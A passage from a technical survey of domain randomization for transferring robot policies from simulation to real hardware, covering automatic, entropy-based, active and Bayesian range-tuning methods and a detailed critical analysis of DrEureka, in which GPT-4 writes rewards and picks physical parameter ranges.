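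Widening the ranges gradually also speeds up learning. Akkaya and colleagues took four sets of ranges that the algorithm had found and trained new policies on each, keeping the ranges fixed from the start. All of these policies learned more slowly than one whose ranges widened during training, and those with the widest ranges learned the slowest.

The trained policy seems to identify the cube it is holding, as the theory of Chen, Hu and colleagues suggests. In 10,000 simulated trials, a flip took about 1.6 seconds less once the policy had handled the cube for a while. When the researchers erased the policy's memory mid-trial, flips slowed again. A small network could also use the memory to classify the cube as larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy.

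### The widest distribution above a floor

Automatic domain randomization uses its data wastefully, because each test rollout informs only one boundary. With 17 parameters there are 34 boundaries, and at 240 rollouts each, moving all of them once takes 8,160 tests. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, adjust all the ranges together. They state the goal as an optimization problem:

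$$\max_{\theta,\,\phi}\ \mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\theta,\phi) \ge \alpha.$$

Here $\nu_\phi$ is the distribution from which training draws the parameters, and $\phi$ describes its shape. $G$ is the share of rollouts in which the policy, with network weights $\theta$, succeeds under that distribution, and $\alpha$ is the lowest acceptable share. $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For a single parameter drawn uniformly from a range, it is the logarithm of the range's width. The algorithm therefore looks for the widest distribution that keeps the success rate at or above $\alpha$.

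In practice, it alternates between training the policy and reshaping the distribution. To predict the success rate under a new distribution, it reuses the $K$ rollouts that the policy has just trained on:

$$\hat{G} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\nu_{\text{new}}(\xi_k)}{\nu_{\text{old}}(\xi_k)}\,\sigma_k,$$

where $\sigma_k$ is 1 if rollout $k$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the new distribution makes a slippery bowl twice as likely, a success with a slippery bowl counts double. This estimate is reliable only near the old distribution, so a second constraint limits how far each update can go. When the success rate drops below the floor, the algorithm moves to a nearby distribution with a higher one.

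Tiboni and colleagues illustrate the floor with a cart that must balance on a frictionless slope by pushing against gravity. Suppose its strongest push equals half its weight. No policy can then hold it in place on slopes steeper than 30°. If training draws slopes evenly, a perfect policy meets a floor of 0.9 when the slopes range up to about 33° in either direction, and a floor of 0.5 when they range up to 60°. A low floor thus allows training to include many slopes on which the cart cannot balance. In the experiment, the policies learned to balance on every feasible slope whichever floor was used. The researchers chose 0.5 for all their other tests.

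In one of these tests, a real arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. The box's centre of mass was off-centre and unknown to the policy. Training varied 17 parameters, and each method got 30 rollouts on the real arm.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% |
| Fixed wide ranges | 0.02% | 0% |
| Automatic domain randomization | 30% | 27% |
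| LSDR, which fits the distribution to a fixed wide range | 38% | 47% |
| Entropy maximization | 67% | 60% |

Fixed wide ranges did worse than no randomization. Entropy maximization clearly beat automatic domain randomization, with 18 successes on the real arm against 8. But the experiment was far smaller than OpenAI's, and small experiments disadvantage inefficient methods most. Entropy maximization's lead over LSDR, which had 14 successes, could be due to chance.

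Despite the floor, performance declined late in training in two simulated tasks, walking and swimming, probably because the distribution had spread to include very hard or impossible environments. The researchers therefore kept the best policy from the whole run.

### Drawing difficult values more often

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz et al., 2019) keeps the ranges fixed and changes how often training draws each value within them. (This method and OpenAI's automatic domain randomization are both called ADR.) The method needs a reference simulation, usually the simulator with its default settings. For each new parameter vector, it runs the current policy once with the new values and once in the reference simulation. A second network, the discriminator, then predicts from the movements which simulation produced each run.

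The programs that propose the vectors are themselves learning. They earn

$$r = \log D(\tau),$$

where $D(\tau)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the rollout $\tau$ coming from the varied simulation. The reward is therefore high where the policy behaves recognisably differently from usual. Ten or fifteen of these programs work in parallel, and an extra term in their training pushes them apart so that they do not all propose the same values. The policy trains on the proposed worlds. As it improves there, its behaviour becomes more like its behaviour in the reference simulation, the reward falls, and the proposals move elsewhere.

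Mehta and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated spacecraft that must land softly. They varied only the strength of its main engine, from 8 to 20, with 13 as the default. Weak engines make the task harder, and a policy trained evenly on the whole range failed with them. Active domain randomization sampled engine strengths roughly evenly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines, with which the policy was struggling. By 800,000 steps the policy had mastered those, and the sampling shifted to weak engines. The final policy landed well at nearly every strength.

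On a small real robot arm, with 125 attempts per method in each condition, policies trained this way performed at least as well as policies trained on uniform random draws, and their results varied less.

Different behaviour is only an indirect sign of difficulty. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says it signals a "probable weakness" in the policy, but a policy can be correct to lift a heavy bowl more slowly than a light one. If a policy failed in the same way in both simulations, the proposing programs would receive little reward.

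The search can also concentrate on settings that make the task impossible. In Mehta and colleagues' first experiments, engine strength ranged from 6 to 20. The draws clustered below 8, where the spacecraft almost always hits the ground too fast, and the policies became useless. The researchers found the cause by inspecting the simulation and raised the lower limit. They consider this an advantage of the method, because the uneven draws showed that the range was faulty before anyone had tried the policy on a robot.

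### Matching simulated to real movements

The methods so far use no data from the real robot, so nothing tells them whether the real parameters lie near the middle of a range or outside it. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, use a few real rollouts to move the distribution towards reality. Their method, SimOpt, begins with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over the parameters and trains a policy on it. The policy runs three times on the real robot and thousands of times in simulation, each time with a different parameter vector. SimOpt then shifts the distribution to reduce

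$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\big[D(\tau_\xi, \tau_{\text{real}})\big],$$

where $D$ here measures how far the simulated movements are from the real ones. A limit on each shift keeps the new distribution in a region that the policy has trained on. The policy then trains again, and the cycle repeats.

In one of the two real tasks, an arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a slanted hole. It missed at first, but after two cycles, which used six real rollouts, it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. In the other task, opening a drawer, it succeeded in all 20 attempts after one cycle with three real rollouts. The reward was calculated only in simulation, so the robot needed just its joint angles and the tracked position of the peg or drawer handle.

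The researchers also compared SimOpt with wide fixed randomization in a simulated drawer task. When the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the policy learned to open the drawer. At 10 cm, it reached the handle but never opened the drawer. SimOpt started from a narrow distribution and adapted to a cabinet 15 cm away in three cycles and to one 22 cm away in five.

Simulated movement can closely match the real robot's even when the parameters are wrong. Chebotar and colleagues found that errors in joint compliance and damping could partly cancel out. A policy trained on such values may transfer well to the task at hand but fail on another where the errors no longer cancel.

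### The cross-entropy method and CMA-ES

SimOpt's update belongs to a family of search methods that need only a score for each set of parameter values they try, not the simulator's equations. The simplest, the **cross-entropy method**, draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best few, fits a new distribution to them, and repeats.

Suppose that a real bowl slides 12 cm after a standard push, and only its friction is unknown. Simulated bowls with friction 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 slide 18, 10.3, 7.2, 5.5 and 4.5 cm. The second and third come closest to 12 cm, so the next draws centre on their average friction, 0.425, and spread less widely. If the best two draws in that round are 0.30 and 0.37, the centre moves to 0.335, closer to the true value of 0.3. With so few candidates, the distribution can narrow too early around a wrong value, so users normally draw many more.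 SimOpt draws 9,600 per update and weights every candidate by its score instead of keeping a fixed number of them.

**CMA-ES** (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also samples from a bell-shaped distribution and moves it towards the best candidates, but it uses the directions of earlier moves to set the distribution's shape and size. It stretches the distribution along directions that have worked. If heavier bowls score well only when they are also more slippery, it comes to vary weight and slipperiness together. It takes larger steps when successive moves point the same way and smaller ones when they cancel out. Because it carries this information from round to round, it can work with about ten candidates per round for ten parameters. It uses only the ranking of the candidates, so one extreme score cannot distort the search. In failure search, the score can be how badly a policy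 performs.

### Inferring a whole distribution

A single bell shape has one peak, but the real data may fit several separate explanations. BayesSim therefore estimates the full probability distribution of the parameters $\xi$ given the real movements $x$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\xi \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \xi)\, p(\xi),$$

where $p(\xi)$ is the distribution assumed before seeing any data. The difficulty is $p(x \mid \xi)$. A simulator can produce movements for a given $\xi$, but it does not report how probable a particular movement was.

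An older solution is to simulate many parameter vectors and keep those whose movements come close to the real ones. This wastes most of the simulations, especially when there are many parameters. Ramos and colleagues instead train a network to predict the parameters from the simulated movements. Its output is a mixture of Gaussians, which can represent several explanations of the same movements. They then give it the real movements and use the output as the distribution of parameters for training.

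BayesSim uses one small set of real recordings and doesn't need to return to the robot repeatedly, as SimOpt does. In Ramos and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on the inferred distribution were more robust than policies trained on the initial uniform distribution.

### Bayesian optimization of the ranges

SimOpt and BayesSim try to make the simulation resemble reality, which is only a means to good performance. BayRn, the method in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020), optimizes real performance directly:

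$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi\ J_{\text{real}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big),$$

where $\theta^*(\phi)$ is the policy that results from training on the distribution $\phi$, and $J_{\text{real}}$ is its return on the real robot. To evaluate one candidate distribution, BayRn trains a policy on it from start to finish and then runs that policy several times on the robot. The candidates must therefore be few.

**Bayesian optimization** is a search method for problems where each evaluation takes a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. For any untried candidate, the model gives a predicted score and the uncertainty of that prediction. A formula combines the two to pick the next candidate, often by adding them. If the model predicts a success rate of 70% ± 2 for one distribution and 60% ± 15 for another, the sums are 72 and 75, so the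 search tries the second. The second may turn out to be worse, but testing it should reduce the model's uncertainty more.

BayRn needs real rollouts for every candidate, so twenty candidates with five rollouts each would need 100, far more than SimOpt's three to six. It also needs a way to measure the reward on the real robot. A follow-up method, *BayRnTune* (2023), reduces training by fine-tuning earlier policies, so not every candidate needs training from scratch. Bayesian optimization also works poorly with large numbers of parameters, which is one reason Mehta and colleagues chose a different kind of search.

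### What people still choose

Automated ranges are now a standard feature of simulation software. *Isaac Lab* includes automatic domain randomization, with ready-made settings for robot hands that grasp and lift objects. Users can change most physical parameters while a simulation is running, but they must set object sizes beforehand, so a range of cube sizes that widens over time is harder to implement. The *Isaac Lab* report also describes a project on Spot, a four-legged robot, that used evolutionary strategies, the family of algorithms that includes CMA-ES, to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. The robot then ran at up to 5.2 m/s, nearly three times its default limit.

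Fixed distributions are also still used. In *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, Díez and Aznar (2026) trained a navigation system on 45,225 simulated images from a fixed distribution, then adapted it with 4,556 real ones. They consider it impractical or unsafe to tune a simulator through repeated real-world trials on low-cost robots.

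People still make many of the choices in an adaptive method. For the peg task, Chebotar and colleagues supplied starting values and spreads for 35 quantities, from the stiffness of the rope to the size of the hole. The BayRnTune team listed the search range for every parameter, such as 0.5 to 1.25 for the friction of a puck. Tiboni and colleagues write that their method replaces tuning many distributions with a single rule for what counts as success, but someone still has to write that rule and list the parameters.

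Akkaya and colleagues point out that their algorithm cannot vary an effect that the simulator does not model. To cover such effects, they disturbed the hand's commands and pushed the cube with forces from randomly generated networks. The random networks worked better than networks trained to be as disruptive as possible, and the researchers attribute this to the greater variety of random disturbances.

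The algorithms also have no information about what their numbers stand for. By the end of OpenAI's training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², although it is close to 9.8 everywhere on Earth. The wide range may still have helped, since a wrong value for gravity has some of the same effects as a wrong value for the cube's weight. But the algorithm widened the range only because the policy kept succeeding, and it would have treated friction or a camera angle the same way. It also draws each parameter independently, so a shiny bowl is no more likely to be slippery than a dull one. And if the bowl task's parameters don't include a second bowl, none of these methods will add one.

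## DrEureka: a language model picks the physical parameters and their ranges

An algorithm that adjusts ranges has no use for a parameter's name. A language model does, because its training text covers what friction and gravity do to a moving robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, asked GPT-4, OpenAI's language model from 2023, to choose the randomization ranges. Their main test used the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, which had to run at 2 m/s along a 5-metre track. The method has four stages:

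1. GPT-4 writes the reward as code, and training with that reward produces a first policy.
2. A program changes one simulation parameter at a time and records the values at which the first policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 reads the list of parameters with these intervals and proposes 16 sets of randomization ranges.
4. The researchers train policies on each set, with the same reward, and run them on the real robot.

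### Reward code with a safety instruction

The first stage extends Eureka, an earlier method by several of the same researchers. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's variables, and writes several reward functions. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each one. GPT-4 then receives the policies' scores and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and rewrites the best reward function. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) reports that Eureka tries 16 rewards per round and that its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks in 29 simulated environments.

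A policy can score well in simulation by straining its motors or moving in ways that would damage a real robot. Ma and colleagues therefore added a safety instruction to the task description. For running, it asks for a level torso about 34 cm above the ground, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. GPT-4's final reward for each step was

$$r = e^{-|v-2|}\; e^{-5|h-0.34|}\; e^{-5\lVert g-g^*\rVert}\; L\; e^{-0.1\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert},$$

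where $v$ is the forward speed, $h$ the height of the torso, $g$ the direction of gravity as the robot's body feels it, and $g^*$ the same direction when the body is level. $L$ is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. The last factor compares each action with the one before. Because the reward is a product, speed cannot make up for a bad posture. A robot that runs at exactly 2 m/s with its torso 10 cm too low gets at most 61% of the full reward, and one with a joint past its limit gets nothing. The human-written reward for the same task is a sum of twelve weighted terms.

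Without the safety instruction, the policy ran slightly faster in simulation (1.83 against 1.70 m/s), but it dragged three feet and a hip along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line. With the safety instruction, and still without any randomization, the real robot ran at 1.21 m/s.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found the same weakness in other reward searches. Of 67 policies for simulated humanoid walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural.

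### The reward-aware physics prior

The first policy has trained only at the simulator's default settings. To find out how far each setting can move before this policy fails, Ma and colleagues compute what they call a reward-aware physics prior. It is an interval for each parameter, and its ends are the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. The procedure is short:

1. Choose a parameter and start with an empty interval.
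2. Set the parameter to one value from a list of test values, and leave all other parameters at their defaults.
3. Run the first policy. If its score meets the success criterion, stretch the interval to include the value.
4. Repeat with the remaining test values, then move on to the next parameter.

The procedure takes little time because it involves no training and the rollouts can run in parallel. For running, the score is the sum of $e^{-(v-2)^2/0.25}$ over the rollout, so a time step at 2 m/s counts 1 and one at 1.5 m/s counts 0.37. The score doesn't include posture or motor strain, so the interval can still contain a friction value at which the robot keeps its speed only by pushing very hard.

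The test values span several orders of magnitude because suitable values do too. The researchers searched one of four general ranges for each of the robot's 13 parameters: 0 to 10, 0 to 1, −10 to 10, or 0 to 2. The table shows eight of the parameters, with one of GPT-4's later choices in the last column.

| Parameter | Searched | Prior | GPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
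| Restitution (bounciness) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Added mass, kg | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift of the centre of mass, m | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (normal = 1) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Joint friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 |
| Speed of random pushes, m/s | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Change in gravity, m/s² | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

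The prior narrowed the general search range most where that range was unrealistic for the parameter. It reduced the limit on the centre-of-mass shift from 10 metres, many times the robot's length, to 10 centimetres, and the limit on joint friction by a factor of 1,000. It left the search ranges for friction and restitution unchanged.

### What GPT-4 chose

In the third stage, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the task and a list of the 13 parameters with their intervals. They asked it to decide whether varying each parameter would be useful and to give a range with a reason. They warned it that more randomization makes the task harder to learn within a fixed computing budget, and told it that the chosen ranges "do not need to cover most of the range". They sampled 16 answers independently.

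GPT-4 gave reasons for its ranges that were based on the task. In the answer shown in the table, it halved the restitution interval with the comment "Lower range as we're not focusing on bouncing". It kept only a fifth of the gravity interval, for "Small tweaks to represent minor slopes". The gravity comment is physically sound, since a sideways pull of 0.2 m/s² has the same effect as a slope of about 1.2°. By contrast, OpenAI's automatic domain randomization had widened its gravity range only because the policy kept succeeding.

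However, the stated reasons may not explain the numbers. In this answer, 11 of the 13 ranges are between 40 and 60% as wide as the interval in the prior. The exceptions are gravity, at 20%, and motor strength, at 67%. A rule that halves every interval around its normal value would have produced a similar list without any knowledge of robots. Ma and colleagues did not include such a rule in their comparisons. Because the cuts to each range multiply, the 13 ranges together cover only about one part in 15,000 of the space that the prior allows.

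GPT-4 was also free to leave parameters out, but in the three published answers, one for each task, it kept every parameter on the list. People had written the lists, so in these examples GPT-4 chose only the ranges for properties that people had already selected.

### Speeds on the real robot

For comparison, Ma and colleagues used the reward and ranges from an existing open-source project on the same robot. They also kept GPT-4's reward fixed and replaced only the ranges. Two search methods from the previous section, the cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimization, chose ranges using results from the real robot. Each number is a mean with its standard deviation.

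| Reward | Ranges | Speed, m/s | Distance, m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |
| GPT-4, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| GPT-4 | Human | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | Full intervals of the prior | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 ± 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | Random ranges inside the prior | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 ± 1.80 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 without the prior | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 ± 1.25 |
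| GPT-4 | Cross-entropy method, with the prior | 1.46 ± 0.12 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | Bayesian optimization, with the prior | 1.28 ± 0.62 | 4.00 ± 1.73 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the prior, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the prior, best of 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |

On this track the best policy was 39% faster than the human design, and the average policy was 26% faster. The paper's introduction reports different gains, 34% in speed and 20% in distance, across several terrains. The researchers tested terrain by running their best policy on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet. In the abstract, Ma and colleagues claim only that the results are "competitive" with human designs.

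The evidence better supports the weaker claim, because the policies learned different tasks. The human-designed policy learned to run at any speed the user requests, and the researchers tested it at 2 m/s. The DrEureka policies learned to run only at 2 m/s, which should give them an advantage at that speed. Ma and colleagues write that the ranking matters less to them than whether the method produces a usable policy.

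### What the reward, the prior and the choice of ranges contribute

On the real robot, GPT-4's reward did about as well as the human one, reaching 1.35 m/s compared with 1.32 m/s when both used the human ranges. But GPT-4's reward took less engineering. In simulation, the policy trained with the human reward made little progress without a schedule that gradually raised the target speed. GPT-4's reward needed no schedule and led to faster learning.

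The prior had a much larger effect. Without it, 15 of GPT-4's 16 policies moved so jerkily on the robot that many set off the motors' protective shutdown, and the researchers counted all 15 as 0 m/s. Since the average across all 16 was 0.09 m/s, the remaining policy must have run at about 16 × 0.09 = 1.4 m/s, slightly faster than the human design. So GPT-4 found workable ranges without the prior, but only once in 16 attempts.

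Without the prior, GPT-4 most obviously lacked the scale of each parameter. The prompt listed names such as "dof_friction_range" but gave no numbers. For most kinds of friction, 0 to 1 would be a reasonable guess, but the prior for this robot's joints ends at 0.01. In another test, the researchers gave GPT-4 the general search ranges instead of the prior. The result was just as bad (0.08 m/s), which is understandable because those ranges include changes in gravity larger than gravity itself.

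Neither test shows that the intervals have to come from the policy's own performance, which is what "reward-aware" means here. A list of typical values from an engineer might have helped GPT-4 just as much. The table also shows how well the prior works without a language model. Training on the full intervals gave 1.43 m/s, about as fast as training on the human ranges.

GPT-4's choice of ranges within the prior added an average of 0.23 m/s to that figure. This gain is uncertain because Ma and colleagues trained each configuration with only three random seeds, so a standard deviation of 0.45 m/s leaves an uncertainty of about 0.26 m/s in the mean. Torque measurements from the real robot provide some supporting evidence. Policies trained on the full intervals used more torque at the hip than policies trained on GPT-4's ranges, and the researchers attribute the extra torque to the very wide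 friction range.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) also found that moderate ranges worked best, in this case for a two-legged robot and ranges set by people. The policies missed the requested forward speed by 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.27 m/s with wide ranges and 0.20 m/s with moderate ones. Moderate narrowing can therefore help even without a language model, which again leaves open how much GPT-4's knowledge of physics mattered.

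The gap between GPT-4's ranges and random ones is much larger, 1.66 against 0.98 m/s, but random ranges are a weak baseline. A range whose two ends are drawn uniformly from an interval misses the middle of that interval half of the time. For added mass, balance and gravity, the middle is the normal value, so seven out of eight random configurations would leave out at least one of these values. This may be why random ranges did even worse than the full intervals, which always include them. In the GPT-4 answer printed in the paper, the ranges for all three parameters include the normal value. The comparison shows that GPT-4 chose better than chance, but a simple rule might have done so too.

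The numerical searches had the same budget of 16 configurations. The cross-entropy method tried four in each of four rounds, while Bayesian optimization began with eight and then added eight more, one at a time. Each configuration has 26 numbers, the lower and upper ends of 13 ranges, so four candidates per round provide very little information for a search. Still, the cross-entropy method reached 1.46 m/s and completed the track every time. When it started without the prior, using the simulator's defaults and a variance of 1 for every parameter, it produced policies that did not move forward.

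The searches are slower than DrEureka because they need results from the robot before choosing the next configuration. The cross-entropy search took 10 hours and Bayesian optimization took 20, while DrEureka trained its 16 configurations in parallel and took 3.

### A cube and a yoga ball

In a second task, a low-cost robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube in its palm as far as possible. The policy received only the angles of the hand's 16 joints, with no images of the cube.

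| | Rotation, radians | Time before dropping the cube, s |
|---|---|---|
| Human design | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 20.00 ± 0.00 |
| DrEureka, average | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 16.29 ± 6.28 |
| DrEureka, best | 9.39 ± 4.15 | 20.00 ± 0.00 |

The best DrEureka policy turned the cube about one and a half times, while the human-designed policy turned it about half a turn. That is 2.9 times as far, or 190% more, although the paper's introduction gives the increase as nearly 300%. On average, the DrEureka policies turned the cube somewhat farther than the human-designed policy, but they sometimes dropped it, which the human-designed policy never did.

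In this task the prior narrowed the ranges little or not at all. The intervals in GPT-4's prompt for the hand's friction and joint stiffness, and for the cube's mass, centre of mass and bounciness, are identical to the ranges the researchers had searched. Those ranges were already sensible. For example, the cube's centre of mass could shift by at most 1 cm, compared with 10 m for the running robot. GPT-4 therefore worked from scales that people had set, and some of its policies still did well, which supports the suspicion that plausible scales matter more than tests of the first policy.

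The prompt also stated that the real cube weighed 0.046 kg, and GPT-4 chose a range of 0.04 to 0.05 kg. Someone who had weighed the cube could have picked that range without a language model. Ma and colleagues changed both the reward and the ranges in this task and didn't test them separately, so the cube results are weak evidence about the effect of the ranges alone.

The third task had no human design to copy. The four-legged robot had to balance and walk on an inflated yoga ball 34 inches (86 cm) across. The simulator could only represent the ball as a rigid solid, but the prompt to GPT-4 described the real one as hollow, bouncy and deformable. GPT-4 set the ball's bounciness to between 0.4 and 0.9, although the prior allowed anything from 0 to 1, and explained that the policy had to handle a bouncy ball. A purely numerical method could not have used this description and would have needed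 measurements of the real ball or real-world trials.

In the lab, where a person held a strap to catch it if it fell, the robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds, compared with 10.7 seconds in the randomized simulation. Outdoors, with limits on its speed, it kept going for more than four minutes on grass, pavements and wooden bridges, and recovered when someone kicked the ball.

The experiment shows that the whole pipeline can solve a new and difficult task, but not whether GPT-4's ranges were necessary, because the researchers report no policy trained on other ranges or without randomization. The simulation also contained a network, trained by other researchers on recordings from a real robot, that predicts the motors' real torques.

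### Interactions and gaps that the intervals miss

The prior tests one parameter at a time, but training draws all of them at once. Suppose that a gripper presses on both sides of a bowl with a force of 10 newtons. With friction $\mu$ it can hold up to $20\mu$ newtons, and a bowl of $m$ kilograms weighs about $10m$ newtons, so the grip holds if

$$m \le 2\mu.$$

Suppose a bowl has a default friction of 0.5 and a default mass of 0.5 kg. In the test, the gripper succeeds down to a friction of 0.25 when only friction is lowered, and up to a mass of 1 kg when only mass is raised. Both values therefore go into the prior, but the gripper drops a 1 kg bowl with friction 0.25 because it can hold only half that weight. If training samples friction uniformly from 0.25 to 1 and mass uniformly from 0.1 to 1 kg, about 9% of the bowls are too heavy to hold. These ranges also exclude bowls that the gripper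 could lift, such as a 1.5 kg bowl with friction 0.9.

Curtis and colleagues compared interval methods with a learned distribution that can fit a region of any shape. The learned distribution did particularly well when the easier region was off-centre, irregular, or involved parameters that depend on one another. They deliberately chose wide ranges with few workable settings, so the advantage would be smaller in milder cases.

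GPT-4 might well have learned that heavy bowls need more friction, but the output format can't express this link between weight and friction. GPT-4 must return two numbers for each parameter, the ends of its range, and these ranges again describe a box. Choosing ranges by what the parameters mean therefore has the same limitation as OpenAI's automatic method.

An interval can also contain single values that fail, because the procedure stores only the lowest and highest success. Here is an invented test of the running robot's friction:

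| Friction | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | failure | success | success | failure | success |

The interval is 0.5 to 10, although the policy failed at 5. The success at 10 may have been luck, and without that one rollout the interval would have ended at 1. More rollouts per value would reduce this problem, and recording failures inside an interval would reveal the gaps.

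The tests may also exclude some values that a policy could learn to handle. The first policy was never trained with weak motors, and a policy that was might cope with less than half the normal strength. Akkaya and colleagues' algorithm would detect this, because it keeps testing the boundaries as the policy improves and lets the other parameters vary during each test. Ma and colleagues describe training on the full intervals as a stand-in for such algorithms. But those intervals were fixed after testing an early policy on one parameter at a time, so the 1.43 m/s result is weak evidence of how well automatic domain randomization would have performed.

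### Sixteen policies and few trials

Each of the 16 policies had trained in a different set of simulated worlds, so Ma and colleagues could not tell in simulation which configuration was best. They ran them all on the real robot and chose the best one. The highest of 16 noisy results tends to be partly luck, so 1.83 m/s probably overstates how fast the same configuration would run in new trials. The later runs on other terrains partly check this, because they used the policy already chosen. For someone who trains and deploys a single configuration, the average of 1.66 m/s is a better estimate of the speed to expect.

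Testing 16 unknown policies is also a risk to the robot. The researchers say DrEureka has an advantage over the numerical searches because it doesn't need to try out unsafe intermediate policies. It does avoid the repeated rounds of testing, but a user who wants the best of the 16 policies must still run all of them for the first time on real hardware.

Most rows in the table of speeds seem to come from very few runs. For example, three runs of 5, 4 and 4 m would produce exactly the 4.33 ± 0.58 m reported for the full intervals. Runs of 5, 5 and 2 m would produce the figure for Bayesian optimization, so a single early fall could explain why it looks worse than the cross-entropy method. This is enough evidence to distinguish policies that run from policies that collapse, but hardly enough to rank the ones between 1.2 and 1.5 m/s.

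GPT-4's training text may also have included the open-source code with the human ranges, so it might have recalled an answer instead of working one out. Ma and colleagues argue that a model that remembered those ranges would have produced reasonable ones without the prior, which GPT-4 mostly failed to do. But the researchers had added joint stiffness, damping, friction and inertia, which the human design did not vary. Even a model that remembered every published range would have had to guess those four, and one bad guess can ruin training. The failure without the prior therefore doesn't rule out that GPT-4 remembered the rest. The yoga ball task is better evidence against recall, because nobody had published ranges for it.

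The DrEureka paper lists three limitations: GPT-4 receives no images, the ranges stay fixed during training, and the method cannot predict which policy will work best on the real robot. The lack of images would matter a great deal in the bowl task, because GPT-4 could choose a range for the bowl's friction but could not see from a photograph of the kitchen that the lamp stands on the left.

### Later comparisons

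In *DexSim2Real*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran DrEureka on a robot arm with a four-fingered hand, as a baseline for their own method. All the simulation-trained methods used the same simulator and the same amount of graphics-processor time, 48 hours. The six tasks included stacking blocks, inserting a peg and pouring. Each method had 50 trials per task on the real robot, repeated for three random seeds, and two people judged success without knowing which method they were watching.

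| Method | Average success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges | 45.2% |
| Automatic range adjustment | 54.2% |
| DrEureka | 65.1% |
| Zeng and colleagues' own method | 78.2% |

DrEureka beat the automatic ranges on all six tasks, by the widest margin when the hand had to rotate a cube (61.8% against 42.5%). With 900 trials per method, this comparison is much stronger statistical evidence than the original experiment, and it comes from other researchers. But it compares whole methods, and DrEureka also writes its own reward, so the ranges may account for only part of its lead. Zeng and colleagues' own method, which uses a vision-language model to compare simulated and real images, also has touch sensing and a training curriculum.

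*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares methods for the reward stage. It puts 14 published methods, including DrEureka, into one software framework and runs six of them with equal amounts of policy training. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and most of the other differences were too small to be reliable. Of 30 design choices, only four clearly helped, including giving the language model a summary of the training feedback. All the experiments were in simulation and concerned rewards, so they don't test DrEureka's parameter ranges. Still, they suggest caution about crediting a good result to one part of a pipeline.

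GPT-4 is also an old model, and results of this kind can depend heavily on the model. Li and colleagues describe ASPIRE, a system in which a language model writes and debugs the program that controls a robot. On a nut-assembly task, it succeeded in 9% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 and 98% with Opus 5, with everything else unchanged. Writing a control program is a different task from choosing ranges, but a newer model might correctly estimate the usual scale of joint friction, which would make the prior matter less than it did in 2024. Repeating the test without the prior would be an easy way to find out, at least in simulation, where GPT-4's poor ranges had already made training unstable.

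### A method that keeps away from failures

Every stage of DrEureka after reward generation makes the simulated worlds more manageable. The prior excludes values outside the range where the first policy succeeds, the prompt includes a warning against too much randomization, and GPT-4 narrows the ranges further. This makes sense in training because the aim is a policy that works on a real robot.

When DrEureka computes the prior, it finds conditions in which the first policy fails, such as motors at well under half strength, but it uses them only to decide where an interval ends. Someone looking for failures would keep those values, check whether another policy could succeed there, and look more closely at the boundary. In the bowl task, suppose a wet bowl has a friction of 0.1. If the first policy drops every bowl with that friction, the value falls outside the interval, so no later policy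 trains on a wet bowl and a test that draws from the same ranges never includes one.

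## Adjusting the simulation from images, failures and training results

DrEureka's language model receives only text and sets the randomization ranges before training, so it gets no evidence that, for example, the simulated kitchen is darker than the real one or the robot keeps dropping wet bowls. Later systems provide such evidence through photographs, videos of failed rollouts or training results. All of them use variation to train a robot, although some start with conditions in which it fails.

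### Scoring how real an image looks

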